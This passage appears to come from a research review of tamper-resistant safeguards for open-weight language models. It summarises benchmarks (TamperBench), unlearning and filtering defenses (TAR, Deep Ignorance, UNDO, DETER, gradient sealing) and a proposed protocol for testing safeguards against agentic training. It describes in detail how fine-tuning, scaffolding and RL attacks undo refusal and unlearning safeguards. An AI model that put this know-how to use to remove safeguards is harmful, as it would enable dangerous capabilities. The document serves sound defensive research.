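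TAR also weakened the model's refusals, as the last row of the table shows. Qi and colleagues suggest that the new training may have overwritten some of the earlier safety training. In a rough calculation with Dombrowski and colleagues' formula, the undefended model scores about 0.16 (71.1% accuracy times 22.2% compliance). The first version of TAR scores about 0.26 if we use the 45% accuracy from the chat format, so the safeguard would have made the model more dangerous. These compliance rates are for harmful requests in general, and the rate for biology requests could be different.

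### TamperBench and several hundred steps

*TamperBench* (February 2026) avoids several of these errors. It tested 21 models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with published defenses, against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, it tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful. It measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1 by whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is.

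They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this rule, a model can look dangerous even if the attack has ruined its general abilities. When they dropped the rule and trained Qwen3-8B purely for harmfulness, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the rule, at least one attack raised each of the 21 models above 0.74. Harmful fine-tuning worked about equally well with LoRA (0.81 on average) and without it (0.82). Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful. Two larger models did no better. Under a similar LoRA attack, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 and the 8B version 0.83.

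TAR lowered Llama 3 8B's worst-case StrongREJECT score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the defended model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight of the 27 lost points came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. StrongREJECT also rates the quality of harmful answers, so part of TAR's apparent resistance may come from this damage.

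The developers also rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and attacks still raised average harmfulness to 0.70 or more.

Some defenses did better against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. After the developers tuned the settings of a defense called Booster, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness under this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength LoRA attack, every version, tuned or default, reached at least 0.82. Such a defense might protect against accidents but wouldn't stop an attacker.

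*TamperBench* tests only safeguards that make a model refuse, mostly on small models. Refusing is a behavior, so these results are more relevant to agentic training than WMDP scores are, but a model that refuses a task can usually still do it. A safeguard against agentic training would have to impair the model's ability to do the task.

In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues report that defenses lasted only several hundred steps in independent tests, and that the methods that hold out longer usually greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

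The number of steps is a poor measure for comparing attacks, however. The larger attack on RepNoise took 2,500 steps with four examples in each, and the main attacks on TAR took 1,000 steps with up to 64. The TAR attack with 64 examples per step took fewer steps than the RepNoise attack but used about ten times as much computation.

The difference would be even greater for agents. An attack like the ones on TAR processes about 8 million tokens in 500 steps. An attacker who trained on 16 trajectories per step, each as long as those in LIMI, would process as many in 12 steps. A safeguard that withstood 500 steps of short texts could therefore fail after a dozen steps of agentic training without having become any weaker.

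### Agents that need no training

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) show that safeguards against fine-tuning can also fail without any training, because the model may already have the ability the safeguard was meant to block.

This is a serious problem for a safeguard against agents, because an attacker can often turn a model into an agent with software alone. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools, runs whatever command the model writes, adds the result to the prompt, and asks for the next step. A chatbot user might reasonably make the same requests, for example by pasting in an error message and asking what to type next.

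If the released model is good at suggesting the next step, resistance to fine-tuning may not prevent people from using it as an agent. The safeguard would have to make the model bad at long tasks while leaving it good at each short step. That may be possible to some extent, since small errors add up over many steps and a model can lose track of a plan. But the surrounding software can reduce both problems, for example by keeping notes, checking results and returning to an earlier point after a mistake.

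This argument is an inference from safeguards on refusals and knowledge. Its weakest assumption is that a model that handles single steps well can, with some help from software, work as a competent agent. If planning over long tasks is a separate ability that software can't supply, an attacker would still need to train the model.

### A low score is weak evidence

A model's score as an agent depends on the software around it, the number of attempts and the time allowed. Casper and colleagues note that a few training examples or repeated rounds of reasoning can make a model much more capable than advertised, and that this hidden potential is poorly understood in open-weight models.

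Test software can affect results much as the chat format does on WMDP. If the test program expects commands in a format the model doesn't use, every attempt fails, however good the model's plan is. The smallest model in the CodeArts experiments had such problems before training, and a tester could easily have mistaken them for a lack of skill.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker can often check each result and keep one that works. A model that completes a task 2% of the time looks almost harmless in a test with one attempt per task, but with 50 independent attempts, it has a 64% chance of completing the task at least once. A step limit can also make a model look less capable than it is. If a task takes 60 steps and the test stops after 30, even an agent that could finish the task will score zero.

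Even if a safeguarded model fails all of 50 attempts, its chance of success on each attempt could still be almost 6% (at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming the chance is the same each time). At 6%, about 63% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, which is plenty for RL to learn from. To show that the success rate is below 0.1%, where RL would be slow, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

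General damage to a model can be mistaken for a successful safeguard. TAR was meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge, but it also cut the score on short programs by more than half. A safeguard trained on trajectories would probably damage coding and reasoning more directly, and the model would then do badly on agentic tests because it had become worse in general. TAR is only suggestive evidence for this, because a method that changes the weights more selectively might do less harm.

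### A protocol for testing agentic safeguards

Few developers currently test for tampering at all. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. A test of a safeguard against agentic training could combine the better practices described above in six steps:

1. Choose the baselines. The testers compare the safeguarded model with the same model without the safeguard, and with a version that never had agentic training, if one exists. They also include a smaller undefended model with similar coding and math scores. If the smaller model is just as poor an agent, the safeguard has achieved no more than releasing a weaker model would.

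2. Choose the tasks. These should range from about five steps to several hundred and cover more than software, for example web research and office work. A program or a person checks the final result. None of the tasks should appear in the data for the safeguard or for the attacks. The testers run every model with at least two kinds of surrounding software, many attempts and a generous time limit. They record how often the model starts to use tools, how often its commands run, and how often it finishes, since these numbers help to distinguish a reluctant model from an incapable one.

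3. Attack in several different ways. One group of attacks changes only the software. Others use SFT on trajectories (with LoRA and with full fine-tuning), RL that starts with easy tasks, or SFT followed by RL. A final group consists of ordinary customization, such as training on math, code or a company's records, to see whether users would remove the safeguard by accident. Within each group, the testers vary the learning rate, the schedule and the format of the data. The groups should count separately, so that 20 variants of one attack can't outweigh a single success with another.

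4. Report the worst case. For the most promising settings, the testers repeat the attack with different random seeds. Five runs are too few, because an attack that succeeds one time in five will fail in all five runs about a third of the time. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. Choosing the best of many runs also rewards luck in the scoring, so the testers should select the attack on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

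5. Measure the cost of breaking the safeguard. This is the lowest cost at which any attack brings a model to, say, 90% of the undefended model's score while preserving at least 90% of the attacked model's other abilities. It should include computing, data, labor and failed runs. The testers can then calculate

   relative resistance = cost for the safeguarded model ÷ cost for the model without agentic training

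If the ratio is close to 0, the safeguard hides a skill that is still in the weights. If it is close to 1, the attacker has to do about as much work as if the model had never learned the skill. A ratio above 1 means the safeguard hinders training.

6. Check the useful abilities. Before any attack, the safeguarded model should write out solutions to math problems, write and explain code, follow instructions, summarize long documents, plan, and interpret error messages. Multiple-choice tests aren't enough. The testers also check that it still refuses harmful requests and that users can customize it. The developer should decide in advance how much loss is acceptable.

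The ratio in the fifth step is probably the hardest number to get, because it requires a comparable model that has never learned to act as an agent. Without that model, the testers could still report the cost in dollars, which is the figure an attacker would care about.

The cost is only an upper limit, since someone may later find a cheaper attack. Qi and colleagues compare this with the way certifiers rate safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A developer could similarly claim that a model withstands $10,000 of computing by a team that has only public trajectories. If no attack succeeds within the budget, the result is "more than $10,000", and people can decide whether that is enough for that model.

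The testers should start with the attacks that change only the software, because they cost the least. If one of these already turns the safeguarded model into a good agent, the testers have little reason to pay for the training runs.

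## Defenses that held longer, and whether they suit skills

Four approaches have resisted relearning better than most earlier defenses, at least in their developers' own tests. One filters the pretraining data, another rebuilds an unlearned model from damaged weights, a third suppresses a subject during pretraining, and the fourth blocks the gradients that forbidden training would use. Most of the evidence concerns knowledge, but rebuilding from damaged weights was also tested on a skill, multiplication and division, which makes it the most informative approach about agents.

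### Filtering the pretraining data

*Deep Ignorance* pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. A language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set, and a filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. In the main part of pretraining, the filter removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the total. For the final phase, *Deep Ignorance* also tried sending flagged documents to a small classifier, which cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the paper found no loss of unrelated abilities.

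They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the forget set for two passes, or 305 million tokens. Two of the runs trained all the weights and two used LoRA. Other attacks altered the model's internal activity directly. The filtered models were the most resistant in every case but one. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring back any biology knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's internal activity on hazardous text.

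The team also made it harder to score well on the test without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard WMDP biology questions, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives.

This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, but the published curves average the four fine-tuning runs, which all used the same learning rate, and a determined attacker would try others. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and the team acknowledges that a few thousand more steps would take very little extra compute. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training data, which for real hazards could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help.

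A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even with the abstract in the prompt. But no combination of defenses still worked when the model was fine-tuned and then given this open-book test. The team points out that anyone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model, which limits the harm.

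Filtering has worked less well on behavior than on knowledge. In earlier work, filtering toxic and harmful text out of pretraining data sometimes made models easier to manipulate with prompts. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering didn't consistently make such models more resistant to fine-tuning. The paper's tentative explanation is that filtering works for knowledge because precise facts come from a small share of the documents, while a propensity such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise facts.

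Agentic skill includes both propensities, such as using a tool instead of answering directly, and abilities, such as recovering from a failed command. Neither seems likely to come from a small share of the documents.

### Same outputs, different relearning speeds

Filtering requires the developer to sort the whole corpus and train from scratch. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a less demanding way to get the same resistance. They first asked whether unlearning would hold if it changed the model's outputs perfectly.

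They trained a small model, with 100 million parameters, on equal amounts of English and Korean. They also trained an "oracle", a model with the same design that saw only the English. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on both languages by minimizing

KL divergence = sum over tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)

where p is the probability the oracle gives to a token and q is the probability the bilingual model gives to it. The divergence is zero only when the two models make identical predictions, and training brought it close to zero. The bilingual model now handled Korean as badly as a model that had never seen the language.

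When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The results were similar for arithmetic, where the oracle had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division.

This is a problem for any safeguard that trains a finished model to give different outputs. Even if the model perfectly imitates one that never had the ability, the ability can remain in its weights. A safeguarded model could behave exactly like one without agentic training in every test before an attack, yet become an agent much faster once attacked.

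### Damaging the weights and rebuilding the model

The third model's results suggested distillation as a remedy. In distillation, a student model learns to copy a teacher's outputs, so a randomly initialized student learns only what those outputs show. Lee and colleagues used three standard methods, including RMU, to make models unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division, then distilled each model into a randomly initialized student. The students relearned more slowly than their teachers in every case, and some relearned almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

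Training a fresh student is expensive, so the team developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model only partly before repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

With α = 0 the weights don't change, and with α = 1 and β = 1 the student starts from random weights. The main experiments used β = 0.1, so the damage came largely from shrinking the original weights. The team then distilled the unlearned model into the damaged student until the student regained 95% of its teacher's performance on the retained material or had gone through the pretraining data once.

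At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The compute saving may be smaller, because Lee and colleagues count training steps, and in distillation the teacher must also process the text. If that adds a third to the compute per step, the usual rule of thumb for models of equal size, the range becomes 80% to 107%. The developer has also already spent compute training the original model.

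The two targets needed very different amounts of damage. Korean became noticeably slower to relearn at α = 0.2, but resistance to relearning multiplication and division improved meaningfully only at α = 0.55 and above, when less than half of each original weight is left.

One possible reason is that Korean and English text have little in common, whereas multiplication uses the same digits and probably some of the same internal mechanisms as addition, which the model had to keep. If so, removing a skill that overlaps with retained skills requires damaging the model more, and agentic skill overlaps with more retained skills than multiplication does. But the difference could also come from the measurements, because Korean was measured by loss, which changes gradually, and arithmetic by the share of correct answers, which can hide small changes.

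The results were weaker on a realistic model. With α = 0.25, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP biology and cybersecurity in Gemma 2 2B under seven kinds of attack. But it lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues think the results were weaker because they distilled on only 0.015% of the amount of text used in pretraining.

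### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

DETER, which Glarou and Jaggi published in November 2026, combines data filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Using a classifier, they scored a large collection of educational web pages for medical content and removed the highest-scoring pages, which made up 20% of the tokens. They pretrained on the rest, and after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed pages. This added about 2% to the compute.

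To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, and counted the tokens it needed to match a model pretrained on unfiltered data at predicting unseen PubMed text. They let the attacker use the learning rate that reached this level fastest.

| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
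| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Timing seems to matter more than the method. Gradient ascent on the same pages raised the number of tokens by only 6% over filtering alone when applied to the finished 521-million-parameter model, but more than thirteenfold when applied during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that gradient ascent and ordinary training complement each other, since gradient ascent opposes medical predictions while ordinary training keeps supporting useful predictions elsewhere.

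They also found that a model's ignorance on release does little to predict its resistance to fine-tuning. Optimizers keep a running record of past gradients. When the suppression steps and ordinary steps shared this record, a small model's loss on medical text at the end of pretraining rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when the records were separate. But the model with the shared record was no harder to fine-tune, and almost all of its extra ignorance disappeared within a few steps.

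Undoing DETER in the largest model took only about 51 fine-tuning steps of 40,960 tokens each, and undoing filtering took two or three. Resistance grew with model size, but no faster than the amount of pretraining. Undoing DETER took 0.017% as many tokens as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.010% for the largest. Glarou and Jaggi also used a gentler setting for the largest model, and they pretrained each model only once.

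### Why filtering looks strong in one study and weak in the other

Filtering withstood 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* but failed after 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's DETER experiments, a roughly 3,000-fold difference. The results are compatible because *Deep Ignorance* tests whether a model can answer specific questions about hazardous biology, while the DETER experiments test how well it predicts medical prose.

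Before the attack, their largest filtered model was already close to the target, with a loss on PubMed text only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's (about 23% higher perplexity). A model could close much of that gap by picking up the style and common vocabulary of biomedical papers, without learning many facts.

Their results on medical questions support this. The filtered model with 521 million parameters reached the PubMed target after 0.12 million tokens of fine-tuning. Its loss on the correct answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before the fine-tuning and 1.54 above it afterwards, so the attack recovered nothing on this measure.

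The models also differed in size and training data. The unfiltered model with 1.03 billion parameters was trained on only about 20 billion tokens, so matching its knowledge of medicine was a modest goal. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had almost seven times as many parameters and were trained on 27 times as much text.

The same caution applies to DETER's twentyfold advantage over filtering. The largest DETER model's PubMed loss started 8.04 above the unfiltered model's, so it had much further to fall. After 16 million tokens of fine-tuning, the DETER model still did worse than the filtered model on medical questions, which suggests real resistance. But by then it had no advantage over a method that filters out individual medical words and phrases.

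Researchers who test a safeguard against agentic training will also have to choose whether to measure loss or completed tasks. Much of a trajectory is formatting and routine commands, so a model could learn to predict trajectories well after a few training steps and still be unable to finish a task. The safeguard would then look weaker on loss than on completed tasks.

### Blocking the gradient

Gradient sealing, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, works on a finished model and aims to prevent the model from learning something new. It starts from a bound on what an attacker can gain from one small training step:

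gain in forbidden ability ≤ η × K × ‖g_F‖ + a term proportional to η²

Here η is the learning rate, K limits how quickly the forbidden ability can change as the weights change, and g_F is the part of the attacker's gradient in directions that affect that ability. A training step moves the weights by −η times the gradient. If only certain directions affect the ability, only movement in those directions can change it, so a defender who shrinks g_F also shrinks the possible gain.

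Li and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network whose forbidden score is w × u. If w = 0 on release, the score is zero whatever u is, so a network with u = 1 and one with u = 0.1 give identical outputs. When an attacker trains them to score 1, the second learns a hundred times more slowly at first. Its gradient on w is a tenth as large, and each change to w has a tenth of the effect, so the first step raises its score by 0.01 × η rather than η, where η is the learning rate.

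In a real language model, the method uses gates, which control how much of a signal passes through a layer. The Llama and Qwen models in the experiments use a gate function called SiLU, which is u × sigmoid(u) for an input u. Its slope is 0.5 at u = 0, about −0.05 at u = −4, and even closer to zero as u decreases further. This slope multiplies any training signal that passes through the gate, so a gate with a very negative input hardly learns.

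The developer first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject and records which gates' inputs rise. They then return to the original model and train it to push those inputs below a threshold τ, such as −4, by adding a penalty:

seal loss = average of (u − τ)² wherever u is above τ

The rest of the loss lowers the probability of forbidden answers and preserves performance on the retain set.

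To test whether sealing prevents new learning, Li and colleagues used the fictional authors from TOFU. The defender had 200 questions and answers about 20 authors the model had never learned about, and the attacker fine-tuned it on 200 others about the same authors. The table shows the highest extraction strength, as a percentage, that the attacker reached while keeping at least 90% of the model's general performance:

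| Model | No defense | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.1 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 66.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98.5 | 98.4 |

The 90% cutoff probably explains much of the large swings, since a small change in general performance can decide whether a result counts. Without the cutoff, sealing made much less difference. After five passes over the attack data, it had lowered extraction strength by less than five points on four models and raised it slightly on the other two. Sealing usually beat the other defenses in the comparison, but most of them hardly helped.

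The results on hazardous knowledge look better, but the attack was too weak to show much about sealing. After 125 steps of fine-tuning, the sealed version of Zephyr-7B scored 34.1% on WMDP biology, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model. A version protected by RMU scored 34.8% in the same test, so the attack also failed against a defense that Łucki and colleagues undid on the same model with ten harmless examples.

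The attack also partly undid the sealing. In Qwen3.5 2B, sealing reduced the average absolute slope of the selected gates from 0.400 to 0.308 on the attacker's text, and ten passes of fine-tuning raised it to 0.374. Even at release, before the attack, only about 3% of the gate inputs were below the threshold.

Every attack used SFT on all the weights, with one random seed and a learning rate fixed in advance for each model. Li and colleagues did not test LoRA, RL, a longer warmup or fine-tuning on the retain set, and some of these broke TAR. They did check that customization still works, and after training on economics, three sealed models came within 0.005 of the undefended models' loss. This is encouraging, but economics has little in common with facts about fictional authors.

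### The size of a small agentic fine-tune

Undoing DETER at 1 billion parameters took 2.09 million tokens, fewer than one real agentic fine-tune used. The 78 LIMI trajectories that Xiao and colleagues used to train GLM-4.5 came to about 3.3 million tokens, about 1.6 times as many. About 49 of those trajectories would match the DETER figure. If a safeguard against agentic training took the same number of tokens to undo as DETER, someone who repeated the LIMI training would undo it before finishing a single pass through the data.

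However, there are good reasons not to read the comparison this way:

- **The starting points differ.** GLM-4.5 was already an agent, while the DETER model had to learn about a subject that its developers had kept from it.
- **The finish lines differ.** DETER's budget ends when the model predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The LIMI figure is the size of a dataset that improved a benchmark score, and a smaller one might have been enough.
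- **The models differ in size.** GLM-4.5 has about 345 times as many parameters, and nobody knows how DETER's resistance would grow over that range.
- **A trajectory token usually teaches less.** Trajectories contain tool output that the model doesn't need to learn to write, and much of the rest is predictable.

*SoFT* (2026) gives an idea of how predictable trajectories are. This fine-tuning method changes the model's target only where the model gave the demonstrated token too low a probability. At one setting, it changed the target for 9.3% of tokens in records of terminal work and 25.5% in records of tool calls. At those rates, the LIMI set would contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million tokens the model could learn from, which is less than DETER's budget. This is a rough estimate because the true share depends on the model and the setting.

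The same number of tokens covers much less training with RL. One experiment in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) trained an agent with GRPO, and its attempts averaged 32,212 tokens and 52 turns. At that length, 2.09 million tokens would cover about 65 attempts, or four groups of 16. That is unlikely to teach a model much, but RL attackers generate their own tokens, so they are limited by compute rather than the supply of text.

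The comparison shows that a safeguard withstanding only a few million tokens of training would be too weak. Even a small set of trajectories contains that many, and an attacker can train on it several times.

### What would an agent filter remove?

Filtering out a subject works because documents about it are recognizable. Two terms from a list of virology vocabulary are a fairly good sign that a page is about viruses. Agentic skill has no similar list, because terms like "error", "retry" and "next step" appear in software manuals, cooking forums and math textbooks.

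A filter could easily find complete trajectories because of their format. But training on general code and reasoning data, such as programming forums and worked math solutions, may rebuild much of the skill. If the developer also removes that data, the model won't be worth releasing.

Filters for knowledge remove a lot of harmless material. To catch 99% of medical documents, Glarou and Jaggi had to accept that more than half of the removed documents weren't medical. This seems to have done little harm to general ability. But an equally cautious filter for agentic skill would remove debugging guides and technical documentation, which the model needs for permitted work.

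DETER's suppression steps would have the same problem. At 1 billion parameters, DETER raised the loss on medical questions by 4.09 and on questions in biology, a neighboring subject, by 0.59. Agentic work is probably closer to coding and planning than medicine is to biology, so the side effects would be larger.

RL weakens these defenses further. *Deep Ignorance* predicts that attackers will struggle to find hazardous text, but they don't need such text to train an agent with RL.

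Filtering or suppressing agentic data during pretraining would probably give less protection than the same methods do against biological knowledge. This is an inference from how widely the components of agentic skill are spread through ordinary text, and from filtering's poor results on toxicity. The weakest step is the assumption that a model can put those components together quickly, which nobody seems to have measured.

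### Evidence that a skill can become slow to relearn

The arithmetic experiments are the best reason to think a defense could work for skills. The models kept addition, a closely related skill, but that didn't make multiplication trivial to learn. A model that had never learned multiplication took much longer to acquire it than one that had merely stopped showing it, and UNDO could make an unlearned model almost as slow.

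Multiplication is narrow, though, and partly a set of facts, such as the times tables. Lee and colleagues also used a very small model and attacked it only with SFT, for at most 500 steps. A large model that already plans, codes and reads error messages has more to build on in learning to act as an agent than their model had in learning to multiply.

A second experiment, in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025), tried to remove a broader skill, Python, from three models with between 14 million and about 1 billion parameters. Like TAR, the method simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model. It then changes a weight only if doing so would hurt the model's Python predictions without hurting its predictions on the retain set. After a fixed amount of relearning by SFT, models treated this way were worse at predicting Python code than models treated with an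 adapted version of TAR.

The retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles, which have little in common with Python functions, so Sondej and colleagues didn't have to preserve math or other programming languages. A safeguard against agents would need code and planning in the retain set, and far fewer weight changes would then pass the test. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted code, which is easier to track than whether the models could write working programs.

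Of the four approaches, distillation into damaged or fresh weights seems the best suited to a skill, because the developer doesn't have to find every document that teaches it. They do need a teacher that is a poor agent but good at everything else, which is difficult to make. RMU was the weakest of the three unlearning methods on arithmetic. It reduced accuracy on multiplication and division to 6.8%, but also reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%. The student distilled from that model was also less resistant. A teacher whose agentic skill was suppressed in one format but not in another would probably still pass the skill on to the student.

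Distillation offers limited protection even when it works. At best, Lee and colleagues produced a model about as slow to learn the forbidden skill as one that had never had it. For agentic skill, the attacker would then have to train a capable chatbot to be an agent for the first time. That is harder than reviving a hidden skill, but AI companies already do this with their own models and publish many of their methods.
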